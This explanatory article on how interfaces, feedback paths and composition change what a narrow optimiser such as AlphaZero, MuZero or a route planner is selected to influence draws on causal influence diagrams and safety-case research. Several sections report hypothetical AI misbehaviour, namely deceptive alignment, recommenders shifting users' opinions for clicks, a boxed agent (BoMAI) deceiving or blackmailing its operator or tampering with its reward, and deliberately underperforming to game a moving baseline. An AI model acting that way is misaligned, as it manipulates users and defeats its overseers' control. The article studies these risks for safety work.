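# How interfaces and composition change what a narrow optimiser can affect

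## Optimisers, scope and the safety claims that rest on it

An optimiser is a process that selects outputs, or the rules that produce outputs, by how well they score on an objective. A chess program is an optimiser because it picks the move most likely to win. So is the training procedure behind a language model, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions score well. A capable optimiser finds solutions that its designers did not think of, so its safety is hard to show in advance.

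Some researchers base safety claims on an optimiser's limits instead of predicting the strategies it will find. These scope claims rest on what the optimiser can influence, or on which effects its scoring favours. For example, an engineer makes a scope claim by calling a chess program harmless because it can only name a move. Such claims depend on how people connect the optimiser to the world, and people can change those connections long after building it.

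### How a chess program chooses a move

In chess the objective is the result of the game, which programmers usually write as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule that takes a position and returns a move, or a probability for each move. A search tries out moves on an internal copy of the board, follows the replies several moves deep and compares the resulting positions using a value, which is an estimate of how good each position is.

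Engines differ in where these parts come from. Stockfish won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship with an evaluation that its programmers had built largely by hand. It scored features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that replaces this hand-built evaluation with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a list of move probabilities **p** (the policy) and a number v (the value). The search uses **p** to choose which moves to explore and v to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games.

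The network starts out random and improves by self-play. The search picks the moves for both sides, the rules of chess give the result z, and training then changes the network's weights θ so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the policy towards **π**, the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. AlphaZero contains two optimisers, a search that selects moves and a training process that selects the network. It is also a narrow optimiser, meaning one built for a single kind of task with a fixed set of inputs, outputs and scores. The algorithm handled chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game.

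A finished system does not always run an explicit search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and then played at grandmaster level without explicit search, with a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, also reaches grandmaster level from its policy alone. Whether such a network is itself an optimiser depends on the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word for systems that internally search through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. By that definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though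 a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle. A policy network might resemble the bottle cap, or it might have learned to run a search of its own, and its play alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, training selected the network by a score, so what that score measured still matters.

### Knowing the strategy and knowing the scope

Nobody can list the strategies open to a chess program. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47. People can still know a good deal about a program whose moves they cannot foresee. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. If its programmers had been able to predict every move, they could have played as well as it did. They could not predict every move, but they knew that it would steer towards winning positions.

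The same article describes a hypothetical opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The observer's move-by-move forecasts are the same for both players, but the forecasts for the end of the game differ, because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than it looks, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

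Knowing that a program will win is different from knowing what it can act on. AlphaZero outputs only chess moves, and however original its strategy, no sequence of moves inside the game can empty a bank account. *Rich domain* separates the two matters by defining a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, when it meets two conditions: its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search, and its known mechanics do not let people put absolute bounds on what can happen. Chess as a mathematical game meets only the first condition.

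In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky contrasts "logical" chess, where the universe consists only of a board and two players and the rules are laws of physics, with real chess, where a player might bribe or drug the opponent or move the pieces while nobody is looking. Both games have the same rulebook, so an argument that limits what a player can do needs premises about the setting as well as the player.

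### The exchange over reinforcement learning

In *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with much informal writing on AI safety, Leong (2024) asked whether developers should reach a given level of capability with as little reinforcement learning (RL) as possible. In RL, a system tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. The worry is that RL strengthens any successful method, including deceiving people. Leong suggested imitation as an alternative, but raised the objection that an imitator would still be a black box. Cutting RL could also backfire, since a developer might then need a more intelligent model to get the same useful work.

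One respondent thought little followed from calling a method "RL", because a developer could even set up RL so that it adjusts a model exactly as ordinary learning from examples would. The respondent cared more about how much freedom the optimiser had in finding a solution. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot earns a reward only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres away. If training succeeds at all, the robot may move in a way that looks nothing like walking, and might exploit the physics simulation to launch itself across the map. If the designers instead reward each well-placed step, far fewer solutions will earn the reward. The respondent added that training on such a distant reward hardly ever gets started in practice, so working systems contain a lot of structure that guides the optimiser.

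Another participant was not reassured by that last point, because an optimiser can have enough structure to work and enough freedom to find solutions its programmers never imagined. The example was MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules. Nobody can work out its chess strategies from the source code, and the best available forecast is that it will probably play in ways that win. Similarly, nobody could have deduced from the wiring and learning rules of the human brain that a civilisation of humans would invent nuclear weapons.

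The defender of structured optimisers accepted this and saw no conflict. They argued that safe use requires understanding the scope of an optimisation, which is different from knowing the strategies it will find. MuZero finds unforeseen strategies, but they said it will not be deceptively aligned "in its original form and application".

Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment as a theoretical failure in which a model with its own objective performs well in training only so that training will leave that objective alone. For this to happen, they say, the model must have an objective that extends across its training updates, represent the fact that it is being selected for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually.

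MuZero's board-game setup offers little from which these conditions could arise. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the network observes recent board positions (the last eight in Go and shogi, the last hundred in chess), the program outputs a legal move, and a score of −1, 0 or +1 arrives when the game ends. The inputs don't describe the training process or any later deployment, and the result of a game does not depend on what future updates do to the network. This makes the claim very plausible but does not prove it, because Schrittwieser and colleagues leave MuZero's hidden states free to represent anything that helps prediction, and Hubinger and colleagues allow that a model could pick up fragments of information about its objective through training itself.

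The argument here depends mostly on the words "form and application". Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that forecasts the prices of technology stocks. Its designers might give it data on current AI to improve its forecasts, and the same data might let it work out its own situation. If such data replaced the chess positions, the second condition would no longer look remote, even with the same learning algorithm.

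They would have to train a new network for that. But the application around a finished network can also change. A chess network's moves may appear on a hobbyist's screen, or an accomplice may whisper them to a player in a tournament with prize money. The same weights have different consequences in each case. So the defence of MuZero makes its safety depend partly on the application around it, which its users control. The defence doesn't settle how to judge the algorithm's later uses in video compression and on a reconnaissance aircraft.

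The two participants were close on this point. The critic asked whether the reassurance would extend to a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and of itself, and the defender agreed that improved versions of MuZero in more general environments would be more worrying. Schrittwieser and colleagues were already considering wider uses. They pointed out that planners that need exact rules cannot be used directly in robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants, and suggested that a learned model might make planning possible there.

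### Reach, optimisation scope and effective scope

Three terms help describe precisely what changes when the application changes, and a phone's route planner can illustrate them. When a driver enters a destination, the planner searches the map for the quickest route, adding up typical times for each road from a fixed table.

Reach is everything in the world that a system's outputs can change, whether or not the change affects the score. The planner's reach includes when the driver arrives and how much fuel the car burns. It also includes the noise in a residential lane used as a short cut, and the congestion there once thousands of drivers receive the same advice.

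Optimisation scope is narrower than reach. It consists of the variables through which outputs affect the score, so the optimiser can choose an output for its effect on them. A causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, gives a formal test for this. Because the table is fixed, a route's score depends only on which roads it contains. Noise and congestion are therefore within the planner's reach but outside its optimisation scope. The planner may send cars down the lane all night, but noise never affects which route it chooses, and it never holds cars back from one road to keep it clear for later drivers.

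Effective scope is the reach and the optimisation scope of the whole deployed system, here the planner together with its users, the traffic and the company that maintains it. If the company begins to measure real journeys and keeps whichever version of the planner produces the shortest average time, congestion affects the score. Even if the search code stays the same, the company's selection among versions favours those that shift traffic in ways that shorten the average, perhaps by pushing it onto roads whose residents have no say.

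Proof that a variable lies outside an optimiser's scope rules out selection for effects on that variable, but side effects on it can still be severe. Residents of a lane can lose sleep whether or not the optimiser is selecting for effects on their sleep. A limit on reach, meaning on what the optimiser can affect at all, gives stronger protection where it holds because it also covers accidental effects.

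Developers already rely on both kinds of limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues claims for use in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Several claims are about limits on reach, such as that the system cannot send commands to industrial equipment, cannot enter unauthorised networks, or can call only approved tools. A "goal-limited" claim, that the system has no persistent goals and starts no tasks of its own beyond a defined session, is closer to a limit on optimisation scope. The catalogue also distinguishes limits that designers impose, such as disabling network access, from limits that they assume are intrinsic, such as an inability to do something. An administrator can remove an imposed limit without changing the model.

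*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on optimisation scope. It proposes a model, the Predictor, that answers questions with probabilities and whose training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. No prediction then scores better because of its effects after deployment. The paper argues that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such Predictors are rare among the possible ones, and that no training signal leads towards them. Under assumptions about that rarity and about how training proceeds, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose guarded deployment carries more than a set level of harm.

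The proof depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked on a working system, though it does not require forecasting particular answers. The design includes requirements for data preparation but no algorithm for meeting them. Bengio and colleagues limit the guarantee to misalignment that arises within the Predictor, excluding misuse and honest mistakes. They note that people could still make the Predictor part of an agentic system, one that acts in pursuit of goals.

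Deployment can change reach and optimisation scope in four ways without any change to the optimiser. First, the deployment interface can change. This interface comprises what a system can observe, what it can output, what authority its outputs have and what people measure to score it. A city might, for example, let the route planner set traffic lights. Second, the output can gain authority even if the inputs and outputs stay the same, as when a self-driving car follows the planner's route with no driver to refuse a flooded road. Third, there can be a feedback path, a causal route by which the effects of outputs return to the score or the training data. The company's journey measurements create one. Fourth, composition joins the planner to other models, software, people or organisations, so that the output of one becomes the input of another. An ambulance service might use the planner's travel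 times to decide which crew to send. A general agent, a system that pursues many kinds of task by choosing and calling tools, might call the planner while organising a delivery business.

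## How to tell which parts of the world an optimiser is selected to influence

In an example as small as the route planner, an engineer can see which effects influence the score. A deployed system may have dozens of variables, and an output may affect the score through a chain of several. A causal influence diagram shows these chains so that the engineer can check each variable in turn.

### Drawing the diagram

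The starting point is a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect. Changing one variable can affect the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. The arrows cannot form a loop, so anything that changes over time appears as more than one variable, such as a user's opinion before reading a post and their opinion afterwards.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, turn such a graph into a picture of an optimiser by giving two kinds of variable a special role. A decision node stands for what the optimiser chooses, and a utility node stands for the score. Every other variable is a chance node. Their running example is a machine-learning system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure,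 so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has four arrows:

- physical activity → step count
- physical activity → fitness
- step count → recommended intake
- recommended intake → fitness

Recommended intake is the decision and fitness is the utility. The arrow from the step count into the decision means that the system knows the step count when it chooses.

A diagram like this shows most of a deployment interface. Arrows into the decision show what the system observes, arrows out of it show what its outputs affect, and the utility node shows what people measure. Wiring the output to a new machine opens a new path from the decision to the world. Adding a sensor adds an incoming arrow but no such path, although better information may let the system choose its effects more skilfully.

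The graph records only which variables affect which. To calculate a score, an engineer must also specify the values each variable can take and their probabilities given the variable's direct causes. The exception is the decision, whose probabilities are set by the optimiser's policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected score. Engineers often know the graph without knowing these values and probabilities. For example, the planner's engineers can be sure that journey times come from a fixed table even if they don't know how much noise a thousand cars make in a lane.

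### The test for an incentive

According to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), an optimiser would use its decision to control a variable X when controlling X is useful for the score and the decision can affect X. The 2019 definition required only usefulness. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to bring that about.

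The newer definition uses a hypothetical. Let U be the total score and d some alternative decision. Write X(d) for the value that X would have had under d. Then write U(X(d)) for the score that would result if X took that value while everything else still responded to the actual decision. Given what the optimiser observes, o, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

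E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

In effect, the optimiser in the hypothetical can choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else. If choosing separately would change the expected score, X is a means to the score.

Checking the inequality takes numbers. Theorem 18 of Everitt and colleagues replaces it with a check on the graph. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U:

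D → … → X → … → U

"Admits" means that at least one way of assigning numbers to that graph produces the incentive. "Single-decision" includes choosing a policy for a whole sequence of moves, so the theorem can describe a training run that selects one policy out of many.

The two kinds of limit from the previous section now have exact definitions. An optimiser's reach is every variable downstream of its decision. Its optimisation scope is every variable in its reach that also has a path to the score. For the route planner, the company's journey measurements add an arrow from congestion to the score the company uses to choose between versions.

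A missing path supports a much stronger conclusion than a present one. If the graph has no path from the decision through X to the score, then either the decision cannot affect X, so X(d) always equals X, or X cannot affect the score, so the score is the same whatever value X takes. In both cases U(X(d)) equals U, so the incentive is absent. This holds for any numbers and any policy, so an engineer who is sure of the graph can rule out the incentive without measuring anything.

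When the path is present, the theorem shows only that some numbers would produce the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing an example in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the rest are set to 0. The score then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy picks 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the score would fall from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on X. The real system may have different numbers, so it may not have the incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph cannot show how strong an incentive is compared with others.

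### Two posts and two ways of scoring them

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts to a user and earns a score for clicks. Posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. For example, they suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the choice of score. Suppose the system must show either post A or post B. Post A gets 0.5 clicks on average now and doesn't change the user's opinion, and later clicks also average 0.5. Post B gets 0.4 clicks on average now but shifts the user's opinion, after which later clicks average 0.9. Later clicks depend only on the user's opinion.

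| What counts towards the score | Post A | Post B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate clicks | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Clicks in both periods | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | B |

The reach is the same in both rows, since the system could shift the user's opinion under either score. Under the first score, no path leads from opinion to the score, so opinion is outside the optimisation scope. The second score adds one:

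post → opinion → later clicks → score

The definition gives the same answer. When both periods count, the best policy is to show B, which scores 1.3. If the system still showed B but the user kept the opinion that A would have left, the score would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The difference of 0.4 comes entirely from B's effect on the user's opinion. The optimiser can exploit this effect without any concept of an opinion, because a training procedure that tries both posts and repeats whichever earns more clicks will settle on B.

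A path in the graph shows only that an incentive may exist. If later clicks after B averaged 0.5, the same as after A, there would be no incentive, even though the graph would still contain the path. If they averaged 0.55, there would be an incentive by the formal definition, because a change in opinion would be worth 0.05 clicks, but A would still get more clicks in total, 1.0 to 0.95. B gets more in total only when later clicks after it average more than 0.6. An engineer who finds a path through opinion therefore still has to measure how much the effect is worth and what the optimiser gives up to get it.

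Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by scoring posts on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model would make the predictions from the user's original preferences. Suppose that model correctly predicts later clicks of 0.5 for a user whose opinion nobody has shifted. Post B then scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and A wins with 1.0. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that the user will like.

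The change works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the designers train the predictor on users who have already read B, it may forecast 0.9 later clicks and make B the winner again. Everitt and colleagues propose training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

### Selection in training and reach in deployment

Carey and colleagues see an advantage in analysing incentives because it can assess a whole training regime without examining each model the regime produces. But people usually deploy one model, and they often freeze its weights first, so that it applies the same rule to every input. A frozen model keeps the habits that training selected, but what those habits affect depends on what people connect the model to.

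An engineer therefore needs two diagrams. In the training diagram, the decision is the choice of weights, and the paths from it to the training score show which effects training could have selected for. In the deployment diagram, the decision is the model's output, and the paths from it show what the output can change.

Suppose a company trains a recommender on clicks from both periods, freezes it once it has learned to show B, and puts it in an app that records no clicks. The model still shows B and shifts opinions, because turning off the measurement does not undo the earlier selection. Now suppose the company instead trains a model on immediate clicks, freezes it, and puts it in an app that tracks users for months. If the tracking data only goes into a sales report, it will not cause the model to switch from A to B.

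A model's reach can change while its weights and training diagram stay the same. On a test page with twenty volunteers, a model that shows B shifts at most twenty opinions. On a national news site, the same model could shift millions.

New selection begins when somebody uses a score to change or replace the model. Retraining changes the weights. Tuning may change only a setting, such as how often the app shows posts from strangers. Someone choosing between models may change nothing inside them. Suppose a product manager has two frozen recommenders, one that always shows A and one that always shows B. The manager runs each for long enough to count clicks in both periods and keeps the one with the higher total. The choice of model is a new decision, and it affects total clicks by changing which posts people see and, through those posts, their opinions. The manager keeps the model that shows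 B, perhaps without ever having thought about opinions. That model might have come to show B by accident, during training that rewarded only immediate clicks.

Some optimisation can continue after the weights are frozen. For example, AlphaZero's search still compares moves when its network is fixed. The search scores those moves using positions on an internal board, so recording something new about the players has no effect on it unless someone feeds the record into that computation.

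### An agent in a room that ends the episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to use a missing path to make a very capable general agent safe. They worried that an agent that learns to maximise reward could become able to take control of the process that provides it. Gaining power over the outside world, including people, would then be a good way to get a high reward.

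Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a design that puts the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its outputs only to maximise reward in the current episode, which has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door moves and fills the remaining steps with rewards of 0.

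The agent can still affect the outside world, because the operator may leave and act on what the screen showed. But by then every reward for that episode is fixed, so if the walls hold, the outside world is not in the agent's optimisation scope. Outside events may affect rewards in the next episode, but the agent ignores those rewards when it chooses its current outputs.

The room has to block every other route for information. Cohen and colleagues sketch one with layers of concrete and near-vacuum, plus a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). They say a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

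They found that a good diagram was not enough, because the agent plans with a model of the world that it has to learn. One world-model might predict the reward that the operator types, while another predicts the reward stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that used the second might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory. This plan earns nothing in the real diagram, but it might earn the maximum in the agent's model.

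Cohen and colleagues solve this by making such world-models less probable from the start. They represent each world-model as a simple computer program with a limited amount of memory, ℓ, for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Each program's starting probability is scaled by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so programs that use more memory during an episode start out less probable. A smaller β makes the penalty harsher. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes memory, so the penalty favours programs that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

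The safety proof rests on three assumptions:

- The true environment is among the world-models that the agent considers, and the policy of a human mentor who guides its exploration is among the policies that it considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate world-model that is not "benign" needs more memory during an episode than the true one does. A model is benign if the reward it predicts matches something in the real world that does not depend on the agent's effects outside the room during that episode.
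- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

At the start of each episode, the agent adopts the world-model that it considers most probable. Theorem 5 states that

lim (β → 0) P[from some episode onwards, every adopted world-model is benign] = 1

A harsh enough penalty can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign models as close to 1 as the designers like. The penalty eventually excludes any model that needs more memory than the true one, and the proof assumes that this includes every accurate model that is not benign. Since the agent's model also eventually becomes accurate, only benign models remain.

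The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. For the earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems reasonable, but it is not part of the proof. Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

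There is also little evidence for the memory assumption. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network used by an above-median agent on each. They then compared the network's width with the number of variables describing the task's state. Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks, but two walking tasks, each with 24 variables, had widths of 400 and 1,600, so the number of variables was clearly not the only influence. The comparison was also between different tasks, whereas the assumption concerns one room with and without the world around it. They presented the result as preliminary and named this closer comparison as a next step.

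The 2021 paper also describes a version of BoMAI that earns its score by helping the operator make better predictions. Inside the room, it would have to do so by printing useful text. Cohen and colleagues write that without the room, it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at predicting. The learning algorithm and the task would be the same in both cases, so a claim that this agent is unambitious has to specify the room and its door.

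### Errors in the diagram and in the optimiser

The causal test is only as good as the diagram. Everitt and colleagues accept that the analyst must know the causal relationships, though they note that many of these follow directly from how designers build the agent and its score. They add that relationships that change over time are hard to show in a diagram. An unnecessary arrow may cause a false alarm, but a dangerous system can look safe if an arrow is missing, for instance because the designer left out a physical channel such as a radio signal.

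A diagram can also lack an arrow because the score was carelessly defined. Suppose designers say that their recommender counts only immediate clicks, but they add up clicks over an hour in which each user sees twenty posts. An early post can shift a user's opinion and raise clicks on later posts. This restores the path from posts to the score through opinion, and the designers may not notice because they drew the whole hour as one moment.

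The definition of an incentive concerns optimal policies, but real training may stop well short of reaching one. A weak recommender might never discover that B raises its score later. Its developers could then see no manipulation and wrongly conclude that there is no incentive to manipulate. A stronger version trained on the same score might still learn to do it.

A model can also influence variables that its score gives it no reason to influence. It might have learned to do so under an earlier score, or it might have an internal objective of its own, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues raised. An analyst could draw a second diagram with that objective as the utility node, but would first have to know the objective. The proof for a missing path remains correct in such cases, but it shows only that the current score does not favour influence through X.

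An optimiser can still have side effects, like the noise in the residential lane, even when the diagram is correct and the policy is optimal. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy produces. If post B earned 0.6 immediate clicks instead of 0.4, a system scored only on immediate clicks would always choose it, and users' opinions would shift as before. BoMAI's operator might carry out a medical treatment that sounded convincing but was wrong. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. That is less reassuring for a treatment that patients have already received than for a bad research proposal.

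Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing. That works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, but they also say that the operator might unknowingly serve as the agent's instrument.

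Side effects can be systematic too. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If the posts that anger people get the most immediate clicks and also shift their opinions the most, selecting for immediate clicks will also select posts that shift opinions. Removing later clicks from the score would do little to help, so the designers would have to limit the system's reach, for example by taking those posts off the list it can choose from.

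## MuZero in board games, video compression and a reconnaissance aircraft

People have connected MuZero to at least three very different interfaces. DeepMind built it for games in 2019, a U.S. Air Force laboratory adapted it to operate a spy plane's radar in 2020, and by early 2022 YouTube was using a version to compress videos. Comparing the three shows how much of a safety claim about MuZero depends on the algorithm and how much on what it is connected to.

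### How MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses a copy of the rules to work out which position follows each move. MuZero has no such copy, so it learns a substitute. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide its network into three functions:

- The representation function h turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
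- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: **p**ᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

To consider a move and a reply, the program applies g twice and then uses f to judge the outcome, without changing anything on the real board.

The search repeats this many times and builds a tree of possible futures. At each point in the tree it follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

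Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that point. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and rises very slowly.

For example, suppose the search has tried move A 79 times and move B 21 times. A has an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.6, while B has 0.50 and 0.4. The formula gives about 0.64 for A and 0.73 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average value. In board games MuZero runs 800 of these simulations per move and then picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

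Training takes a position from a stored game and runs the dynamics function forward along the next five moves that the program really played. It then changes the weights θ to reduce

l(θ) = Σₖ [lʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(**π**ₖ, **p**ᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The value and policy terms and c‖θ‖² serve the same purpose as in AlphaZero's formula, though this c differs from the one in the search. The new term, lʳ, penalises errors in predicting the reward u. It is omitted in board games because only the final result counts. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the search guides this training, much as it does in AlphaZero.

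With this method, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

The guarantee that MuZero makes only legal moves comes from the software around its network, not from a rule the network learned. The game software lists the legal moves in the current position, and the program blocks all others. Deeper in the search tree, moves aren't filtered, so the search can explore illegal ones, though the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities.

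The search also matters more in some tasks than in others. Longer searches made MuZero much stronger in Go, but in Atari it still played well when it used only the policy network to choose actions. This difference is important in video compression, where speed matters and a search takes time.

### Choosing a number for every frame

A video codec is a program that shrinks a video for storage and transmission and rebuilds it for viewing. VP9 is a codec format that YouTube uses widely, and libvpx is an open-source program that encodes video in that format. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022), a team at DeepMind and Google gave MuZero control of one libvpx setting, the quantisation parameter (QP).

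For every frame, the encoder needs a QP, a whole number from 0 to 255 that determines how coarsely it rounds the numbers describing the frame. If the rounding step is 4, a value of 47 becomes 48, and if the step is 10, it becomes 50. Coarser rounding leaves fewer distinct values to store, so a high QP saves bits but makes the picture less accurate.

The encoder also has a bitrate constraint, a limit on the average number of bits per second. Mandhane and colleagues used limits from 256 to 768 kilobits per second (kbps) for videos 480 lines high. If a clip opens with somebody talking and ends with a sports highlight, bits used on the talking leave fewer for the action. Many frames also reuse information from earlier ones, so a poor reference frame can lower the quality of the frames that depend on it.

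The encoder first passes through the whole video to measure features such as motion and noise. MuZero's network receives these measurements for every frame, along with the QPs, sizes and accuracy of the frames already encoded, the position and type of the next frame, the length of the video and the target bitrate. The network returns a QP, the encoder applies it to that next frame, and the process repeats.

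A five-second clip at 30 frames a second has 150 frames. With 256 possible QPs for each frame, there are 256^150, or about 10^361, possible sequences. No engineer could examine them all, but every sequence produces some version of the same clip, so the QPs can directly change only a small set of things.

Some of MuZero's strategies surprised people. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, described an example in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022). Engineers had a rule of thumb that the first frame of a scene and a reference frame about ten frames later should both get plenty of bits. MuZero often favoured only one of the two frames, because that was enough in many clips.

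### Scoring a clip against earlier attempts

Turning video quality into a game score was difficult because some clips are much harder to compress than others. A quality target that is trivial for a still landscape would be impossible for a football match. Mandhane and colleagues instead scored each attempt against the program's own record on the same clip at the same target bitrate, a method they called self-competition.

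They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared error between original and compressed pixels falls. For each clip and target, they kept a moving average of PSNR, P̄, and of overshoot, Ō, which is the bitrate minus the target. A new attempt with PSNR P and overshoot O then earns

Return = sgn(P − P̄) · 1[O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0))

The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The bracketed condition equals 1 if true and 0 if false. Quality therefore affects the score only when both the new attempt and the past average stay within the limit. Otherwise the score depends on which exceeds the limit by less.

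These invented examples use a target of 512 kbps and a past average PSNR of 38.0 decibels (dB):

| Past average bitrate | New attempt | Return | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 kbps | 38.4 dB at 510 kbps | +1 | Better quality within the limit |
| 505 kbps | 37.8 dB at 500 kbps | −1 | Worse quality within the limit |
| 505 kbps | 39.5 dB at 520 kbps | −1 | Overshoots when the average did not |
| 530 kbps | 37.0 dB at 520 kbps | +1 | Overshoots by less than the average did |

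The clip in the third row has the highest PSNR but loses because it exceeds the limit. In the fourth row, the lower quality doesn't matter until the program brings the overshoot within the limit. As the program improves, the average it has to beat improves too.

In a causal influence diagram, paths lead from each quantisation parameter (QP) to the score through pixel error and file size. Those variables are in the optimisation scope, as is the number of bits left for later frames. The QPs also affect how long people watch, since a blurry video may drive them away, but viewing time is outside the scope because no path leads from it to the score.

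A bad attempt on a clip lowers the moving average and makes the next attempt on that clip easier to win. An optimiser that maximised its total return over many attempts might therefore benefit from occasionally doing badly on purpose. Mandhane and colleagues train the value prediction to match the return from the current attempt only, so training does not reward QP choices for making later comparisons easier.

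### What the compression tests measured

Mandhane and colleagues trained the system, which they called MuZero-RC (for "rate controller"), on 20,000 short videos. They tested it on 3,062 five-second clips from a public YouTube dataset, encoding each clip at nine target bitrates. They also tested an augmented version, which replaced PSNR in the score with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. Under the new score, finishing 100 kbps below the target counts as much as an extra 0.5 dB of quality.

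| | Standard libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate saved at equal PSNR | (baseline) | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bitrate saved at equal VMAF | (baseline) | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Attempts over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Attempts over by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Attempts within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

Both versions saved bits and broke the limit much less often than the standard encoder. The last row shows the effect of changing the score. The original version earned no credit for leaving part of its bit allowance unused, so it usually finished close to the target. The version that earned credit for unused bits finished close to the target less often. Both versions had the same inputs and outputs.

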